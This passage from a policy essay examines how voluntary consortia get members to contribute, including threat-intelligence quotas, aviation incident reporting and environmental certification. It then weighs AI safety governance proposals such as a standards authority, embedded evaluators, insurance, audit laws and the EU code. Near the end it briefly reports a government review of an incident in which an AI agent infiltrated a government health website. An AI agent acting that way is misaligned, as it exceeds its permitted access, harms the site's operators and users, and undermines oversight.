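At first, each member had to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. According to Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* (2015), experts estimated that attackers created about a million new pieces of malware daily, so each member's quota was about 0.1% of the total. The members' chief executives decided this was too little to matter much.

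They then ran a 90-day trial in which their analysts studied a single ransomware campaign together, and found that each founding company knew something the others did not. The trial also showed that the number of contributions was a poor measure of their value. One company might supply 100 technical clues so common that they fit many campaigns, while another supplied the one clue that identified the attacker.

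CTA became a non-profit in 2017 and replaced the simple count with a scoring system. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017) reports that members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An "observable", such as a malicious file or internet address, earned five points if CTA had not seen it before. Each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or the industry under attack, earned ten.

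| What the member submits | Points for each | Number needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| New observable, no context | 5 | 2,000 |
| New observable with one piece of context | 15 | 667 |
| New observable with three pieces of context | 35 | 286 |

*Threat Intelligence Sharing in Practice* (Jenkins, 2022) reports that members of the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) can see everything the others have shared if their own contributions score above a threshold. CTA does not accept anonymous submissions, so a company that sends poor data does so under its own name. In the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, by contrast, an organisation could receive warnings without sending any.

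CTA kept growing despite the quota. It had 12 members in 2017, and its president told Congress in February 2021 that it had 32 (Daniel, 2021, *Homeland Cybersecurity*). It was still adding members in September 2026, according to Ikusi (2026), which had just joined. The flow of data also grew. Jenkins reported more than 3.5 million indicators a month in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*. A later CTA announcement, carried in Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*, put the figure at 350,000–400,000 a day, roughly three times as much.

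These figures come from CTA and do not show how many companies would have shared without a quota. The members are security companies that collect such data as their business, so the quota may only have kept out firms with little to give. CTA's president, Michael Daniel, would not regard that as a failure. He argued at a 2021 conference that most organisations are bad at sharing technical data and that fewer should try, according to SC Media's *For threat sharing to work, fewer organizations should do it* (2021).

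### Meeting a quota with things nobody needs

A company under a quota has a reason to send whatever is easiest to produce. CTA's scoring system makes this harder by giving no points for observables CTA already has, but a new observable is not necessarily useful. Points for context can also be easy to earn. Jenkins lists the dates when someone first and last saw a piece of malware as context. If a date earned ten points under the 2017 rules, it earned twice as many as the malware it described. He also says that members' automated systems often don't use the context they receive.

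Even an honest member can meet the quota while holding back its most valuable information. Some members share only indicators they have seen at several customers, to protect victims' confidentiality. That is a good reason, but it means a new attack on a single company may go unreported. Jenkins says that no member shares everything and that CTA doesn't expect them to.

Members would earn no points for sharing some useful knowledge. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017, security companies spent days looking for the emails they assumed had carried it. CTA's members compared notes and realised that none of them had seen any. This saved them from a fruitless search, but a company cannot upload the absence of emails as an observable.

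Some evidence suggests that the shared data was worth having. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) says that many members found 40–50% of the data new to them and could act on most of that new data. Palo Alto Networks is a founding member, so it has an interest in presenting the data as valuable. The figure also implies that these members already had at least half of what they received.

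The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) runs a similar exchange and asks members for at least 200 malicious samples a day in return for full access. AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) reports that about 90% of the samples are malicious and that nearly 30% of new ones appear on the list before anywhere else. AMTSO contacts companies that submit too many harmless files. Contributors also check and challenge one another's submissions. Rivals are well suited to this because they can judge a malware sample without visiting each other's premises.

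The exchange receives about 18,500 new samples a week. The quota is 1,400 a week per member, so on average no more than about 13 members can meet it. Even with a quota this size, a small group still does most of the work.

### VirusTotal changes its terms

VirusTotal, a free website owned by Google, lets anyone upload a suspicious file and see whether antivirus programs flag it as dangerous. In 2016 it received about 1.2 million files a day and ran them through some 60 programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Security companies could pay for access to the files and results.

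Some of these companies supplied no scanner of their own. The Register (2016) reported that a growing number of security start-ups were using the data without contributing to it. They paid for access, but subscription fees do not replace the verdicts that make the service useful.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced on 4 May 2016 that scanning companies would have to add their scanners to the public site to keep receiving other scanners' results through the paid service. New applicants also needed, in effect, certification from AMTSO, according to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*. The rule worsened a feud between older and newer antivirus companies. Trend Micro, one of the older companies, publicly endorsed the rule (Genes, in *All in for security*).

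Some newer companies then began contributing, including Invincea and CrowdStrike, which both added scanners within about four months. The timing suggests the rule had an effect, although a company might also want its product on a popular site for publicity.

Other companies could do without the results. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers that VirusTotal's change would not affect them, because the company would still receive all the files and did not rely on anyone else's verdicts. Yet the company had helped found CTA on the principle that every member must contribute. VirusTotal had withheld only the verdicts, and a company that did its own analysis could manage without them.

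A company could also contribute a poor scanner, such as a weaker version than the one it sells or one that largely copies other scanners' verdicts. Independent testing reduces this risk, but the tests would have to continue after the company joined.

### Protection for people who report

US aviation limits the penalties for people who report safety problems. This reward can bring out information that a quota would miss, because the people who most need the protection have just made a mistake.

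In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report.

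The protection has exact limits. The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who made it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it
- broke the rule inadvertently
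- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- had no violation on record from the previous five years.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude doesn't know whether the FAA noticed. Reporting takes a few minutes and may save the pilot's licence. Only pilots who report get this benefit, so it can deter silence.

Airlines run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA. A committee of representatives from the FAA, the airline and usually the employees' union decides whether to accept each report. If it accepts a report, the FAA doesn't fine the employee who filed it or suspend their licence. The committee doesn't accept reports involving crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

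The FAA also normally won't fine an airline that reports its own violation before the agency finds out, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. According to the FAA, the airline flew those planes another 1,451 times after discovering the lapse. An FAA inspector had allowed the flights. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. Protection from fines can therefore encourage moral hazard if the regulator doesn't check that the airline has fixed the problem.

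### Does aviation's shared data prevent accidents?

In 2007, the FAA and the airlines began combining their data in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the system. Airlines supply employees' reports and flight-recorder data without identifying the people involved. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but cannot look up a named competitor's.

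Federal law also generally bars the FAA from publicly disclosing voluntarily submitted information that the agency has designated as protected. The law makes exceptions for criminal investigations and for correcting a continuing danger, and the FAA can use anonymous summaries to explain a change in policy.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to safety improvements in aviation. In the late 1990s, a joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA set out to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. It reported that the risk of death had fallen 83% by 2008.

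The shared database cannot explain much of that fall, because it began only near the end of the period. The team mainly studied past accidents and promoted remedies, including cockpit equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Better aircraft and training would also have saved lives without any consortium. The older NASA reports cannot resolve this either, because reports may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report danger.

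Showing that the data can reveal a danger is easier than showing that someone will act on it. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close to each other near the airport, yet the helicopter route had stayed open.

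### A label that customers trust

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. A certified site must set targets, assign responsibility for them and check its progress, but the standard does not limit how much the site can pollute. An outside auditor, whom the site pays, decides whether it qualifies.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as club goods. A factory could adopt a standard's procedures on its own, but it would not get the reputation that comes with membership.

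The benefit depends on contribution only to the extent that the auditor can tell a working system from written procedures that nobody follows. Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" programme, meaning one with weak monitoring and sanctions. Judging by the evidence from Responsible Care and Sustainable Slopes, one might expect it to achieve nothing.

Their study *Covenants with weak swords*, however, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. It covered more than 3,000 US facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. The researchers adjusted for earlier emissions and compliance with the law, and tried to allow for the possibility that facilities already likely to improve had sought certification. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which covered about 3,700 facilities, they also found that joining improved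 compliance with government regulations.

However, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. One is the 2005 article by King, Lenox and Terlaak that King has cited in favour of environmental management systems in the chemical industry. Both findings could be true if the management system improves performance and the certificate adds little.

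The results may also differ because the standard affects some sites more than others. Nemati, Zheng and Hu suggest that heavy polluters might seek certification to reduce public pressure and government inspections. Certification could then have little effect on their emissions, which might even rise afterwards. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), their study of US makers of transport equipment, they concluded that encouraging certification might reduce toxic releases at large firms.

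Potoski and Prakash (2013) extended their research to other countries in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, while the dispute was still unresolved. The favourable results suggest that a label can sometimes encourage real work even without harsh penalties, but they do not show that any particular certified factory is clean.

### Public money and lighter regulation

Governments sometimes reward members of a voluntary programme with grants or fewer regulatory demands. These rewards can attract firms that don't change anything. Suppose membership is worth 2 a year and applying costs 1. A factory that already meets the requirements gains 1 by joining. A factory that would have to make a new contribution, at a net cost of 7, stays out. The programme then has no effect, even though all its members meet the requirements.

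The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme called the National Environmental Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Members had to commit to environmental improvements beyond what the law required. In return, they received public recognition and modest regulatory relief, including a lower priority for routine inspections. At one point, the programme had more than 500 member facilities.

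Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no good evidence for EPA officials' claims that the Performance Track programme attracted top performers and led them to make significant environmental gains. Members stood out most for their tendency to do outreach with government and community groups. A factory that already works with such groups may value public recognition more than one that pollutes less without publicising it.

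Other assessments were less severe. The EPA's inspector general found in 2007 that some members performed better than average. Rudavsky (2010), in *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, describes "mixed success". But a better-than-average record may only show that firms already performing well joined. To credit the programme, the EPA would have needed to show that members improved more than they would have outside it.

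Larger rewards might have encouraged more expensive improvements, but they would also have gone to factories that had already made those improvements. When the reward is fewer inspections, the government also gives up some of the surveillance that Short and Toffel linked to firms keeping their promises.

A government could avoid some of this waste by paying only for work that it can verify and that the firm had not already done. For example, it might pay for an independent safety test after receiving the results. This is harder when a firm contributes by holding back from doing something, because the government would need to know what the firm had been planning to do.

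### When withholding knowledge is dangerous

Firms will contribute more for warnings that could prevent worse accidents, but withholding those warnings from non-members is also more dangerous. The victims may be customers or passengers who had no say in whether the company joined the consortium.

Early access can reduce the conflict. CTA's members share research with one another, usually 24 to 72 hours before publishing it, so that they can protect their customers before the attackers learn that someone has noticed them. Non-members get the research only when it is published. Members had shared more than 675 reports and other items early by the time of the announcement in Dark Reading. Sharing early requires trust, since a member could publish a competitor's discovery first, but Jenkins says members have tended to help one another instead.

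A short head start may not be enough to hold a consortium together. In the six-firm example, the members had to withhold at least 7/15 of the benefit, or about 47%, to stop a firm from leaving. Suppose a warning is useful for ten days and equally valuable on each day. An outsider that receives it three days late loses 30% of the benefit. A five-day delay would be enough to deter leaving, but it would leave the outsider's customers unprotected for another two days.

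The harm from the delay depends on when the report would otherwise have come out. If a company needs three days to finish its report anyway, sending members a draft does outsiders no harm. If it finishes the report and then waits three days to make membership more attractive, the company has created the danger to outsiders. A consortium can guard against this by setting the publication date before deciding who gets an early copy. Delay also matters less for some products than others. SEMATECH's members had a head start of several months on new machines, but a delay that long would be absurd for a warning about an attack already under way.

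The consortium can also release warnings to everyone and reserve other benefits for contributors. For example, it could tell outsiders about a faulty part but let only members see how they compare with the industry average. VirusTotal did something similar when it withheld verdicts on suspicious files from non-contributors but still shared the files themselves.

AMTSO makes exceptions for organisations that improve security without competing with its members. Independent testing laboratories can use the exchange without submitting samples, and computer emergency response teams can send samples to the whole industry without joining. Non-member security companies can also contribute, and may get limited access to other contributors' data if those contributors allow it.

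That last rule leaves the decision to firms that may compete with the applicant. For urgent warnings, it would be safer to agree in advance what counts as an emergency and let the consortium's staff send the warning without asking members. Otherwise, a company would have to decide whether to help a rival just when the rival's failure might bring it new customers.

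## What could hold AI developers to a shared safety body?

An AI developer can resign from the Frontier Model Forum and keep selling its models, whereas a nuclear utility that resigned from INPO could lose its insurance. The main proposals for AI would give developers something comparable to lose, but they differ in who would notice a breach and whether a company could avoid the penalty by never joining.

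| Proposal | What a defector would lose | Who would detect the breach | Does a non-member escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not yet known, possibly certification | The Authority or auditors it certifies | Yes, unless a law or customers require its approval |
| Matching pledges on evaluators | Reputation, especially with recruits | Evaluators inside the company | Yes |
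| Federal action over broken promises | Money and freedom of action, mostly after a second offence | The Federal Trade Commission, with help from auditors or leaks | Yes, if it promises nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | Cheap cover, or the right to operate | The insurer | Not if it does business in the country |
| Audit laws | Whatever penalty the law sets | The auditor and the state | Not if it does business in the state |
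| EU code of practice | An easier way to show that it obeys the law | The European Commission | It escapes the code but not the law |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

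In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan gives no details of how it would enforce any of this.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a safety body like FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. The industry would provide most of its funding, but its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model.

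At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

A developer that refused to take part in the first stage would lose very little. Hassabis expects recognition as a "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, but a company would earn that recognition by building a capable model, whether or not it submitted the model for review. Others would easily notice a refusal, since releases are public. They would find it harder to object to a company that submitted its model two days before release, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum.

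In the second stage, a developer that refused would lose the American market. A similar threat makes FINRA's members pay their fines, but shutting AI developers out of the market would take a law or government order. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. If they launch the Authority on their own, it will have FINRA's structure but not the legal requirement that keeps brokers in FINRA.

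Customers might supply some of the missing pressure. If hospitals and banks independently decided to buy only from developers that a certified auditor had approved, an expelled company would lose sales. The Authority cannot count on this, and its members would face antitrust trouble if they organised it themselves.

Critics have also accused FINRA of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it may be inclined to see more wrongdoing than FINRA does, but the gap is large.

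The Authority would have a harder job than FINRA because it would depend on a few developers for funding while judging their most valuable products. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory. He also called for independent audits to check whether companies met the standards.

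### Matching pledges on outside evaluators

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as the first step in slowing AI development, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

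The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, and would report incidents. They would also help assess the finished products and how the company trains its models.

Matching is a weak way to fund something expensive. In the six-firm example, if only two firms match each other, each loses 4, and firms gain from matching only when at least four take part.

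A conditional promise could work better. If each of the six firms promised to contribute only if the other five did, every firm would have good reason to agree. But the promise would have to be binding, because otherwise the others would carry on without a firm that refused. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges are public statements, and neither company would have an obvious reason to expel its evaluators just because the other had.

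Hosting evaluators is probably much less of a burden on a developer than delaying a product, so pledges to host them may survive without a clever design. These pledges are valuable mainly because they could make other promises enforceable. If evaluators caught three in four breaches instead of one in four, the fine needed to deter withholding in the six-firm example would fall from 28 to about 9.3, and the threat of expulsion would start to deter shirking.

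For evaluations to hold AI developers to a joint promise, somebody outside the company has to learn what the evaluators found. INPO's grades influenced its members because other chief executives and the insurer saw them. An evaluator who reports only to a company's managers may improve the company's safety, but will not help competitors decide whether it has kept the promise. It also matters who chooses the evaluators, how long their contracts last and whether they may explain in public why they left.

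A company that broke its pledge might find it harder to recruit. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

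This is a real incentive in an industry where a few researchers are worth a great deal, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and interest in a practice doesn't always lead to adopting it. Thezvi also points out that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about safety to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front of the industry to have this influence, so it encourages its competitors to go faster as well as to be more careful.

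An evaluator has nothing to check if a company makes no pledge or only endorses someone else's proposal. Elon Musk, for example, endorsed Amodei's call to pace development, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public.

### Punishing broken promises as deception

A company that breaks a public safety promise may be deceiving its customers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, even in industries without a safety regulator. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes FTC enforcement as a way to give the White House accord some force without a new law.

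The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. The accord signatories promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, which is specific enough to test. The Paris call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is too vague for that. A private promise between competitors would probably not count either, since no customer relied on it.

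Even a clear breach may cost a company little at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine it for a first deceptive statement. The FTC typically gets the company to accept an order, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012 without paying a fine. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. An AI developer might release several generations of models in those seven years.

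The FTC would also need to find out about the breach. It can demand documents once it suspects something, but it has no staff inside AI companies. Embedded evaluators or employees could provide the evidence if their contracts allowed them to speak to the government.

This kind of enforcement punishes only companies that make promises, and a company that commits to a date takes on more legal risk than one that uses vague language. A consortium whose members fear the FTC may therefore write weaker commitments, or lose members that would rather not sign any. A law requiring every developer to publish a safety policy would largely solve this problem. California took this route with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with revenue in the billions.

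### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers of the most capable models to carry liability insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer that the developers own together. This would copy the arrangement that made it hard for nuclear utilities to leave INPO.

Suppose an AI accident would cause $10 billion of damage. A careless developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year, so its expected damage is $100 million a year. Precautions costing $30 million a year would halve that chance and cut the expected damage by $50 million. If an insurer can see which developers have taken the precautions, it can charge them $50 million less, which more than covers the cost of the precautions. If it can't tell, it charges every developer the same premium, and a developer saves $30 million by skipping the precautions.

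The scheme thus depends on inspection. An ordinary insurer may know little about training AI models, whereas a mutual could borrow experts from its members, as INPO does. Like reactor owners, the members would have reason to want honest inspections, because they would share the cost of one another's accidents. But the mutual would need to charge higher premiums to members that failed inspections, or a careless developer would pay no more than the rest.

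The nuclear precedent is weaker in other ways. Insurers can price a reactor accident using decades of operating records, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophic AI accidents. AI losses may also hit several developers at once. If they all use the same flawed training method, discovery of the flaw could lead to attacks on all their models, and a mutual with six members would have nobody else to spread the cost across.

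Insurers also have no financial reason to worry about damage beyond their cover. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and an accident causes $100 billion of damage, the last $90 billion is not their concern. And the insurer pays only if a court can hold the developer responsible, which may be difficult when a criminal has used a model that many companies could have supplied.

Making the insurance compulsory would deal with companies rich enough to cover their own losses. The largest oil companies did not need an insurer, and Google would not need one either. A law could forbid developers to insure themselves, or at least require those that do to pass the same inspections. It would also have to stop the mutual's founders from setting prohibitive terms for a new competitor, because an insurer that can decide who may sell AI models would be an even more powerful gatekeeper than a standards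 body.

### Laws that require audits

A developer cannot avoid a legally required audit by leaving a consortium. Illinois's SB 315 requires such an audit. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt the substance of several state measures, including SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and prevent states from setting their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "reverse federalism".

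A single national rule would spare developers from having to satisfy several states. But if Congress weakened the audit requirement, Illinois could not restore it. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and regards his own federal proposals as a minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both support compulsory audits but disagree about what should happen if the federal version is weak.

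A compulsory audit may still be a poor one, because the developer may choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason to avoid upsetting a client. To address this, California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed registering AI auditors with the state and letting people report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify auditors with bad records, but it would not set standards for what they test.

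Another California bill, SB 813, offered developers a reward for having their AI models certified. In its original 2025 form, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This is a selective incentive in the full sense, because only developers that pass the review get the protection. The private bodies would also have competed for developers' business.

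Competition between certifiers might keep the price of certification down, but it might also lower the standard. Suppose the legal defence that comes with certification is worth $50 million a year to a developer. If a demanding certifier requires $40 million of safety work, the developer gains $10 million. If a lenient one requires only $5 million, the developer gains $45 million. Every developer would prefer the lenient certifier, and the demanding one would have to relax its rules or close.

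The attorney general could prevent this by withdrawing approval from lenient certifiers, if the office had enough experts to recognise them. Otherwise, the defence would protect careless developers, as Responsible Care protected careless chemical companies, and injured people would find it harder to win compensation.

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would regulate developers directly, by legislating safety requirements for every frontier AI company operating in the country. The plan includes independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting, a new regulator and "significant penalties". The same day, the government published a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, and described OpenAI's disclosure of the incident as inadequate.

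Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or threshold for deciding which companies would be covered. The announcement also did not limit how the government could use information in incident reports. Pilots reported more freely once they had some protection from punishment, so a law with heavy penalties and no such protection could encourage companies to leave incidents unreported. The review did recommend exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.

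### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has already tested how much developers will do in return for easier regulation. Its AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

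Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a framework for managing severe risks, send the Commission a report on each model, and normally let independent evaluators test the model. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm. The Commission therefore receives regular information that competitors in a purely private consortium might never see.

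The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information.

Most of the large American developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If Meta was right about the code's demands, signing would have meant accepting extra duties in exchange for a simpler relationship with the regulator, which Meta evidently did not think was worthwhile.

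Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign the EU's code, which is the main difference between the code and the other voluntary arrangements. Meta lost a convenient way to comply, whereas a company that declines to join the Standards Authority may lose nothing. The EU's approach resembles the nuclear insurer's rule that a plant owner had to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight.

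xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. Partial membership of this kind has an advantage for a safety body, since it kept a company that might otherwise have rejected the whole code. The danger is that each company will choose the chapters that cost it least. The Commission limited the damage by requiring xAI to show in another way that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

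These incentives were fairly weak in the first year because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and restrict it or order the supplier to withdraw it from the market.

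By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too soon to tell whether signing is worth much. That will depend on whether the Commission treats signatories differently from non-signatories that behave the same way. Meta's competitors will have less reason to sign a revised code if Meta faces no more questions than they do. If it faces many more, others may sign mainly to avoid scrutiny, and the Commission will need to check that they are doing what the code requires.

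### The argument from aviation and nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw lessons for voluntary AI initiatives from aviation and nuclear power. Their argument is encouraging for the Standards Authority because competing or independent companies in both industries learned to share information about their failures. An AI body could copy some of these industries' methods, such as removing names from incident reports and lending staff to inspect other members.

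But both bodies relied on a regulator, and INPO also had the insurer's backing. Neither case shows that companies would share embarrassing information if nobody had the power to punish them or to protect them from punishment.

AI developers also lose more by sharing than airlines do, because a developer that reports a dangerous capability may reveal its progress, while an airline that describes a confusing runway gives away no commercial secrets. The precedents are therefore stronger evidence for a shared incident system than for a joint promise to delay models.

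### Rules written by the largest companies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. He did not object to guardrails themselves, and Cohere later signed the Paris call.

Compliance can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle more. A $5 million review would take 5% of a company's revenue if it earns $100 million a year, but 0.01% if it earns $50 billion.

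Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and university researchers. But the exemption would end just as a small company became a serious competitor, and the founders of the Authority would have helped decide where the frontier lay. The Authority could reduce this conflict of interest by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting people who don't work for a developer set the threshold.

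### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A rule governing access to the American market would reach foreign companies that wanted American customers. Kahn points out that it would not reach a government that built a powerful model for its own military, since that government would not be interested in selling the model in the United States.

Altman has suggested a wider form of exclusion. Axios reports that he wants an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. Those that complied would get access to the most capable models and to markets. This could influence countries that depend on American AI, but it would have less effect on China, which has capable developers of its own.

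Open-weight models are harder to exclude because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's help. Hassabis says his framework could cover them. The United States could forbid American companies to host a model that had failed its tests, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Kahn describes as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

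If outsiders are this close, members may wonder what their restraint achieves. It can postpone a dangerous capability, but only until an outsider develops it. When an outsider is six months behind, a member that waits three months still delays the capability by three months. If the member waits a year, the outsider gets there first, and the last six months of waiting achieve little except to allow time to prepare defences. Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he combines it with restrictions on chip exports and better protection against the theft and copying of models. These measures would lengthen the period in which restraint is useful.

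### When being first is worth more than membership

Developers may believe that the first to build a much more capable model will gain far more than an ordinary year's profit. In the six-firm example, cooperating permanently at 8 a year was worth 80 to a patient firm. Such a firm will break the agreement for a one-time gain of more than 80, even if the others never cooperate with it again.

Fines would do little to deter a firm from taking a prize this large. Suppose the prize is worth 200 and a loyal member earns 8 a year, so the firm gains 192 by taking it. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to be 768 to offset that gain, or 96 years of a loyal member's earnings. No voluntary body could collect that, and a court might think it excessive.

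A more promising approach is to stop the company before it gains from defecting. A compulsory review before release could do this, because the developer could not win customers until its model passed. But a company can profit from a model without releasing it. Amodei argues that developers are increasingly using AI to build its successors, so the model that matters most may be one that only the company's own researchers use. Hassabis's 30-day review would begin after the company had gained much of the advantage. Evaluators inside the company could see such a model earlier if their access covered training and internal use, but someone would also need the authority to act on their reports.
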